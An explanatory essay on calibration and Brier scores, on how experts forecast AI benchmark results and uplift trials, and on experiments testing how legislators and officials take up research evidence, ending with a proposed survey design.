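Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated legislator who says she is 90% sure of her answers is right about nine times in ten. Researchers can measure calibration by asking survey respondents how confident they are and checking their answers against an answer key.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. For a single answer it is

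(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability she gives that her answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose a legislator is 90% sure of every answer but right only 60% of the time. Each right answer scores 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong answer scores 0.9², or 0.81, with lower scores being better. Her average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. A colleague who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. The legislator knows more than he does, but her score is worse because she is so overconfident.

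If *q* is the share of answers she gets right, her average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part, 0.09, is her penalty for poor calibration. The second part, 0.24, is what she would have scored by saying 60% each time. Better calibration alone would therefore improve her score from 0.33 to 0.24, only slightly better than the score of the colleague who knows nothing. To do much better, she would need to know enough to give high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. Forecasters call this resolution, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists it with calibration as the two components of the score.

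The Brier score penalizes misbelief much more than ignorance. Suppose 100 legislators answer an attributed question about the wet-lab trial. If 20 are 90% sure of the right answer, 30 are 90% sure of the wrong one and 50 say 50%, their average score is 0.37. If the 30 forgot their wrong answer and also said 50%, the average would improve to 0.20, although nobody would have learned anything.

A short test can't show whether one person is calibrated. Someone who is right 90% of the time will still get three or more of ten questions wrong about 7% of the time. Brier scores, where lower is better, also aren't comparable across different sets of questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores from the ForecastBench question set of 0.096 for superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 0.121 for the public. On a set of events that each have a 5% chance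 of happening, someone who always answers 5% would average 0.0475 without knowing anything else about the events.

No researcher seems to have scored legislators or AI company leaders in this way on AI findings. The closest evidence comes from experts who predicted evaluation and trial results before publication.

### Benchmarks that AI systems passed early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities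 that the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

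If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. One such surprise doesn't prove poor calibration, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have missed all four.

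The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI doesn't show that they forecast better in general. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but their individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

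The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, have changed quickly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

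Experts in biology also underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

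No finding existed yet for these experts to know. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared o3 with the virologists only after the forecasters had said how much such a result would matter, so an expert who had read everything published on the subject could still have answered "after 2030".

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

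A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The four best earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and between them they had solved three. So GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI systems could collectively solve, a smaller advance than its score suggests. With so few problems, that score is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The comment is a good reason not to infer too much about AI from the miss, but the forecast was still too low, because the panel was forecasting the record score, which had already reached the level that the median expert expected in 2030.

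### Trials in which AI helped less than expected

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Active Site's wet-lab trial. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of the beginners would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
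| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups. These forecasts are predicted shares, not probabilities that something will happen, so the Brier score doesn't apply to them directly.

Chance could explain the forecast error in the internet-only column, but not the error in the other column. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, which includes the median forecast of 12%. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%.

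The virologists seem to have mainly overestimated beginners, rather than AI. Their median forecast of 40% for beginners with models was 35 points too high, but their forecast for beginners with only the internet was already 23 points too high. Their two medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, although group medians can hide what individuals thought. People who have grown cells for years may have forgotten how many mistakes can kill a culture.

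It is less certain that virologists forecast worse than the other groups. Parry's team found no statistically significant differences when they compared a group with the rest of the sample, and the order of the three groups held in just over 75% of the simulated samples they drew from their data. The team found somewhat stronger evidence when they ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologist among the 15 would be about 1.5%. The team chose the cutoff arbitrarily, so this figure also deserves some caution.

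METR found a similar overestimate among programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The developers chose real tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

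In METR's study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and at the end of the study they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. METR also described the study's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, and asked them to predict the result. It offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

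The developers' predictions of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks were long. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after hours of using the tools. An AI company leader who asks her engineers how much faster AI makes them may therefore get a sincere but badly wrong answer.

Becker's team warn against applying the result to all programming, since the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR also has newer results from a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4%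 less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR doesn't trust these numbers. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. As a result, the experiment lost the people and tasks that AI may help most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

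Some posts claimed that METR's new research showed an 18% productivity boost but left out the warning. Bowley (2026) responded to them in *METR's developer productivity research*. An official who had read only those posts would have a false belief about what METR concluded. If she remembered only the 2025 trial and said that AI slows programmers down, her knowledge would be outdated. A hurried reader could also easily mistake the new result for a slowdown, because METR describes the 18% reduction in time as "a speedup of -18%".

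### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Forecasting benchmark results requires predicting how fast AI will improve. Forecasters in 2022 had to predict the performance of models that didn't exist yet, and most underestimated them. The two trials, by contrast, used models that were already available when people forecast the results, so the main uncertainty was how much a given model would help a person.

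Benchmarks also leave out much of what a person needs to do to benefit from a model. The examiner gives the model a complete question and scores its answer. In the wet lab, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it to the model, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

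Forecasters may have underestimated how hard it is to complete several tasks in a row. If people had an independent 50% chance of completing each of the wet-lab trial's three core tasks, only 12.5% would complete all three. A forecaster who considered each task separately could reasonably expect models to help and still greatly overestimate how many people would complete all three.

Some forecasters may also have overcorrected for underestimating AI and expected too much of it in the laboratory. By the time Parry's team ran their survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, years before most forecasters expected. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is still an open question.

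Two trials are too few to establish a rule that people overestimate practical help. Both used models from the first half or the middle of 2025. The experts also had reasons for optimism, since earlier experiments that Becker's team cite had found that AI shortened programming tasks by 21% and 56%. If newer models help much more, forecasters who overestimated uplift in the wet-lab trial could underestimate it next time. After learning that trial's result, Parry's forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with models would succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77.

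### Policy experts, industry staff and company leaders

LEAP is the best source for comparing professions. At its launch, the panel included 119 people who worked on AI policy, mostly at research organisations such as Brookings and RAND, and 76 from industry, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Few if any of the policy members are legislators or regulators, and the members from leading AI companies are technical staff. The panel is still closer to policymakers and AI company leaders than a sample of the public would be.

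The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy members in pairs on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would do so by chance if the professions didn't differ at all, so a few of the differences may be real, but the comparisons overlap too much for a simple test to determine this. Industry members did not generally expect faster progress than policy members. People can also make similar forecasts without having similar knowledge. For example, a policy researcher and an engineer could both forecast a benchmark score of 14% even if one had followed the results closely and the other had guessed.

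AI company leaders have publicly predicted much faster progress than the median expert. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term as president. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something deserving the name might be five to ten years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of this gap comes from different definitions. The experts were forecasting AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard Altman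 did not commit himself to.

The gap also doesn't show that the leaders are wrong, because it is only a difference between forecasts. LEAP's experts expected progress on LiveCodeBench Pro to come years later than it did. In the spring of 2026, they predicted that the longest 80% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

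Nobody seems to have published a scored record of AI company leaders' predictions, and most of their public statements would be hard to score. A Brier score needs a probability, a date and an agreed way to decide whether the event happened. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He gave a time frame but no probability, and because he said only that this could happen, no outcome would contradict him. Elon Musk of xAI gave a probability when he wrote that AI was about 100% likely to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If he is wrong, his forecast would get close to the worst possible score, but there is no agreed test of whether this has happened.

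An AI company leader could make a forecast that outsiders can score, such as an 80% chance that METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027. Even a good record on such forecasts wouldn't show that she knew the published research, because she sees unreleased models and might predict METR's results accurately without having read any of its reports.

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each in 2030 as the best match. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

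Suppose, for example, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to call progress rapid even if it is slower. The average share she expects is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, so she would answer about 23% even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%. The two numbers are certain to match only if the whole panel would judge progress correctly in either case.

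Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, though he agreed that the report should say "best matching". The institute later reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. Bouchard gives much of the credit to the blogger titotal, who explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An adviser who still quotes a 23% chance of rapid progress from the first version is accurately repeating a claim the institute has since reworded.

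Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee. There was no option for little or no progress, which may have drawn people towards higher forecasts. Murphy replied that anybody who expected less could choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panel members thought that scenario had already happened. The institute could settle this by giving half the panel a less ambitious slow scenario.

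Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute that shows how much a question's format can affect the answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Researchers comparing legislators' calibration with experts' should therefore ask both groups in exactly the same way.

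### Using forecasts to test what people know

A forecasting question tests knowledge once the result has been published, and some forecasts could then come only from people who haven't heard of it. A wrong forecast made before any result exists is not evidence of ignorance.

The LEAP survey on METR's 80% time horizon ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which set a record of 3.1 hours. Respondents who answered in the last three days and predicted a lower record had probably not heard about the new model, unless they expected METR to revise the figure. The survey's organizers could count these answers if they recorded when each one arrived, though there may be very few because the window was so short.

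Forecasts can also suggest which version of a finding people remember. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's older estimate. At METR's newer estimate of 131 days, the record would have reached about 5.8 hours. The experts may have been working from outdated knowledge, or they may have known the faster rate and expected progress to slow down. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right, but the written reasons LEAP also asks its members to give would help.

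The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. The institute announced in July 2025 that o3 had done so. Parry's team began their work after that and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but their median forecast was still 0.3%. Perhaps many of the 77 forecasters hadn't heard about o3's result, or didn't think a written test mattered much. They were also a different sample, and might never have given 1.5%. Asking them what the institute had reported about o3 would have shown how many had heard of the result.

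Three months after the first survey, Parry's team told the forecasters the wet-lab result and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of the 30 may have expected the result and so had no reason to change their estimate. But 22 of the 50 people outside the most accurate group also kept the same estimate. At least some of them were probably surprised by the result but considered it irrelevant to the risk. Researchers who inferred knowledge from changed opinions would have classed them as unaware of the result, even though they had just read it.

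The forecasters also saw one another's estimates before answering again, so the trial's results may not explain all the changes. Seeing those estimates could explain why nine people became more worried after learning that the models had helped less than most had expected. It could also explain much of why the forecasts were noticeably closer together in the second survey.

For a survey of legislators, the most useful part of the design may be the questions about hypothetical results. Parry's team asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners with models succeeded, against 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Before a trial's results are published, a researcher could ask legislators what they expect it to find and which results would change their votes. If a legislator says that no result would change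 her vote, that explains why the published paper doesn't. If another says that a fivefold improvement would persuade her, but she doesn't change her position after the trial finds one, the researcher can ask whether she has heard about the result.

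## Experiments that give evidence to policymakers

A researcher can also tell legislators what a study found and see how their answers change. If a legislator is wrong about the wet-lab trial because she has never heard of it, reading the result should correct her. If she disagrees with the trial, she will be able to state its result afterwards but will still believe what she did before. The researcher should tell only a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Both halves see the same news in the meantime, so the other half's answers show what would have changed anyway.

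If the legislator's belief doesn't change after she reads a result, the reason is still hard to determine. She may have known the result already, or she may have skimmed the text and forgotten it. She may also have learned the result for the first time and decided that models from mid-2025 don't matter to her bill. Some of the forecasters who read the trial's result and kept their estimates of biological risk probably also learned something new and discounted it. Their original estimates may still have come from not knowing the result, so the researcher needs to ask what people know before telling them anything.

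A changed answer can also mislead, because people sometimes give the reply they think the experimenter wants. Someone who has just read that language models did not significantly help beginners can easily guess which answer about today's models the experimenter wants.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes American state legislators pay attention to AI policy. They worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages.

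The emails combined three kinds of content with two themes. Some offices got a story, some got neutral information with a fact sheet, and the control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either ethics or economic and technological competition. Schiff and Schiff mention one story about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December.

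The Schiffs measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, the rates would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. The Schiffs conclude that stories work just as well as expert information. The ethical theme drew as much engagement as the economic one.

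A click shows that somebody in the office, possibly an aide, wanted to see what was behind a link. The Schiffs did not test what anyone learned from it. A legislator who clicked on the story of Williams's arrest might remember it and still not know how often facial recognition makes mistakes. In an article for the London School of Economics, the Schiffs write that stories were "just as persuasive" as expert information and appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly, but they measured neither persuasion nor learning. Their later survey of 129 legislative offices reported attitudes.

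The pattern of clicks hints at demand. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which may be because people who know less want to know more, or because offices in the other states were tired of emails about AI. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the emails did least for legislatures that probably had the least access to information.

Experiments that measured legislators' opinions suggest that a message can get their attention without persuading them. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) showed 496 state legislators messages about food deserts, areas where people can't easily buy healthy food. A map of how common these areas are seemed to affect the legislators' opinions only when it came with a story about an individual. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that messages can undermine state legislators' support for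 childcare policies. A story that gets a legislator to open an email about AI might therefore make her less willing to act on it.

### A session for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what officials did after hearing about research. At a convention in Brasília in 2016, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and several studies which had found that such reminders increase payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked officials in each municipality, usually in the finance department, whether the municipality sent such letters.

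In the group without an invitation, 32% of municipalities did. Attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and more often college-educated than those who stayed away. Comparing the two would confuse the effect of the session with the effect of being that sort of mayor. The standard solution is to compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, and then divide:

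effect of attending = (adoption among the invited − adoption among the uninvited) / share of the invited who attended

An effect of 10 points therefore corresponds to a gap of about 3.8 points between the two groups (0.379 × 10). The method assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who did not attend.

The session made a difference, so some of the mayors without reminder letters had evidently lacked information, rather than knowing the research and rejecting it. The team also found that beliefs about the letters changed lastingly among both mayors and their tax officials. It is less clear that the missing information was a research finding. Perhaps the mayors had never heard of reminder letters, or the session reminded them that unpaid taxes were worth collecting. The team found no increase in another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which is evidence against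 the second possibility. But they accept that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. Vivalt and Coville, whose own experiment followed this one, add that the mayors received template letters, which would have made the policy easier to adopt. A third group that got the letters and a recommendation, but no research, would have shown how much the evidence contributed.

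In a separate experiment, Hjort's team looked more closely at the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then offer tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the findings of a study done elsewhere. They offered tickets worth about $36 on average, which suggests real interest in the findings. The team usually set the price at zero, so 80% to 90% of participants saw a result whatever they had offered.

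On average, officials revised their estimates part of the way toward the study's result. They revised them more for the two large studies, which had 1,420 and 4,667 participants, than for the two small ones, which had about 130 each. This difference was smaller than it should be under statistical theory. Officials revised their estimates by the same amount whether the study came from a rich or a poor country.

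About a quarter of the participants did not change their estimates. They answered within minutes of reading the result, so they probably had not forgotten it. Some may have disagreed that a study in Michigan applied to their town, and others may not have been paying attention. Asking them to repeat the result before giving their new estimate would have distinguished these two groups.

The same experiment suggests that officials can know a policy without knowing its name. In one set of responses, 42% said their municipality had run an early childhood development programme, but only 26% said they had heard of such programmes.

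### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

People should change their beliefs more when a new result is more reliable. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether 400 people in international development do this, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About 84 were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

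Vivalt and Coville asked participants to estimate how much programmes such as school meals would raise school enrolment, and to assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then showed participants invented results from two studies and asked again. They randomly varied whether the more surprising result was better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether it came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

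They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, under which

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate), where *k* = *U* / (*U* + *V*)

*U* is the variance of the person's old estimate, a measure of how unsure she was, and *V* is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with *U* = 1, and reads that a study found a gain of 4. If the study's result is as uncertain as her estimate (*V* = 1), *k* is 1/2 and she should raise her estimate to 3. If the result is much less precise (*V* = 4), *k* is 1/5 and she should raise it only to 2.4.

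Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with a 95% interval 31% too narrow.

Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reacted to new results. Vivalt and Coville infer that the groups may have started with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence. That would suggest that policymakers lack evidence more than they resist it. With 84 policymakers, though, the study was likely to detect only a large difference in bias.

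An official who reads that the wet-lab trial found "no significant difference" and ignores the very wide confidence interval will conclude that the models don't help at all. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval. That number could mislead here, because 153 people seems like a large sample, but only nine of them finished. "Four of 77 finished with models, and five of 76 finished without" is short and shows how few people finished.

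### Danish councillors and the school figures

Both experiments rely on officials understanding the result they read. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that many Danish councillors misread a simple table when they didn't like what it showed. The researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors in November 2014, and 954 took part.

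Councillors first said whether they preferred public or private provision of services. Later, some saw a table of invented figures on two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The first has more satisfied parents, but the second has a higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77% (75% in the article, which doesn't match its own figures). The councillors then answered which school performed best according to the table. Other councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance.

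Councillors were randomly assigned to see the schools labelled either "A" and "B" or as public and private. With the neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly, whatever their opinion of private provision, but with the real labels their answers depended heavily on that opinion. The table gives the share of correct answers at the two extremes of opinion, estimated from the team's published regression results.

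| Supplier with the better figures | Councillors most in favour of private provision | Councillors most in favour of public provision |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road service | 61% | 84% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the one in the last row was not. Some councillors' scores, 38% and 42%, were below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that the worse supplier has more satisfied customers in total, which makes the wrong answer look right. People who like that answer would have little reason to work out the percentages, while people who dislike it would check.

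Baekgaard and colleagues think the councillors who misread the table reasoned towards the conclusion they wanted. Neither ignorance nor disagreement explains these mistakes, because the councillors had the figures in front of them and the survey asked only what the figures showed. The researchers can't rule out that some councillors also drew on what they already knew about public and private schools, though the question told them to use the table alone. Some of the wrong answers must also have been guesses, since there was no "don't know" option. Still, a councillor who leaves a briefing wrongly convinced that the table favoured her side has formed a false belief from accurate evidence.

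Giving councillors more evidence did not make their answers depend less on their opinions. In a third experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries, they saw one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in the share of right answers between councillors at the two extremes of opinion grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose share of right answers rose from 77% to 92%. When the public provider was better, the growth in the gap was not significant.

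A follow-up, *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce this bias more than the public did. Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the original team, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few politicians can deny unambiguous evidence for years and still keep the credibility they need to win elections. Their experiments could not test this because they lasted minutes.

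### Whether political stakes explain the difference

The Brazilian mayors learned about a cheap way of collecting taxes, while the Danish councillors read about a question that divides Danish parties. This difference in political stakes probably partly explains why evidence changed policy in Brazil but was misread by many politicians in Denmark. The best evidence for this explanation is that councillors' opinions stopped affecting their answers when neutral labels removed the political meaning from the same numbers.

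Other results are harder to reconcile with this pattern. Baekgaard's team regarded roads as much less politicised than schools, yet the widest gap in the table concerns a road contractor. In *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026) gave local officials in Ethiopia information about local conditions and what citizens wanted from public services. The officials showed little interest in getting the information, and it didn't change their beliefs or policies. They were bureaucrats, so fear of losing an election probably wasn't the reason. They may have had little to gain from learning what the public wanted, whereas a mayor who sends reminder letters gets more money to spend.

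The source of the information also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two American state legislatures in which policy expertise from lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, although the same expertise did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. The legislators could evidently understand and use the information, so those who ignored the lobbyists were probably discounting the source. In Brazil, the municipalities' national association hosted the session, and Hjort and colleagues say that information from a less trusted source might have been received differently.

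The experiments also measured different outcomes, so their effect sizes can't be ranked. A Danish councillor who misread the school table might still have adopted reminder letters, and a Brazilian mayor might have misread figures on privatisation. To isolate the effect of political stakes, a researcher would have to give the same officials two findings that came from the same source and were equally clear and equally easy to act on, with only one being politically sensitive.

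For AI, such a comparison would need repeating every few years. Jacobson and colleagues describe American AI policy as moving from bipartisan cooperation towards more partisan dispute. The Schiffs' finding that neither theme discouraged legislators dates from 2021. Legislators who now associate AI safety with one party may react differently to the same emails.

### A before-and-after test for AI findings

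A test for legislators could use two findings that bear on different decisions, one from the wet-lab trial and one from METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. Legislators would first answer questions about both. A random half would then read a one-page account of the wet-lab trial, and the other half would read about METR's trial and its later, less certain results. Each half would serve as the control group for the other, and every legislator would learn something.

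For each finding, the researcher asks an attributed question to test recall, a belief question, and a question about a policy choice. For the wet-lab trial, the policy question could be how to divide a research fund between repeating the trial with current models and improving the screening of DNA orders.

This choice could involve real money, as it did when Vivalt and Coville had participants divide a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, then carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. Few people would give away real money just to please an interviewer. But the choice depends on more than the finding, so a legislator may accept the result and still keep the same split.

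Legislators answer all three questions before reading, immediately afterwards, and about six weeks later. Someone from a different organisation should run the last round, so that participants have less reason to repeat what the first researcher seemed to want. Comparing the rounds distinguishes cases that a single test would treat as the same.

| Before reading | Straight after | Six weeks later | Likely explanation |
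|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the result | States it, changes belief | Still does both | Ignorance caused the earlier belief |
| Doesn't know the result | States it, keeps belief | Still does both | Ignorance at first, now disagreement |
| States the result, believes otherwise | No change | No change | Disagreement throughout |
| Doesn't know the result | Misstates it | Misstates it | Misreading |
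| Doesn't know the result | States it, changes belief | Forgets it, returns to old belief | Learning that faded, or politeness |

Six weeks after reading about a trial, a legislator may have forgotten the result but kept the belief it gave her. Her failure to recall the trial therefore doesn't mean that reading about it had no effect.

A hypothetical test with 50 legislators in each half illustrates what this design could detect. At the start, 20% of both groups know the trial's result and 30% doubt that models would help a beginner much. Six weeks later, 60% of those who read about the result know it, compared with 24% of the others, and 40% doubt that models would help much, compared with 32%. The reading therefore raised knowledge by 36 percentage points and doubt by 8. Dividing 8 by 36, as with the mayors' attendance, suggests that about 22% of the legislators who learned the result from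 the reading changed their minds because of it. This estimate assumes that the reading changed the minds only of legislators who remembered the result.

The 36-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points. So with 100 legislators, the researcher could show that they learned the finding but not whether it persuaded them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, a simple comparison of the two halves at the end would need about 560 legislators in each.

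A researcher can get more data from a small group by giving each person several findings. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He prepared material on 16 real bills and briefed each member on four of them, chosen at random. This gave him about 300 briefed combinations of member and bill to compare with 900 unbriefed ones, though answers from the same person are not fully independent. A researcher with eight AI findings could use the same design, and could include some that suit each party's position. She could also test whether legislators' opinions distort how they read the findings by labelling the two laboratory groups "A" and "B" for some legislators, as the Danish team did with schools.

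People who work in the same office share information, which would make it harder to compare those who were given the evidence with those who weren't. In Brazil the tax officials' beliefs changed along with the mayors', so a researcher should assign a legislator and her aides to the same group. The researcher should also ask at the end whether anyone has discussed the findings with colleagues.

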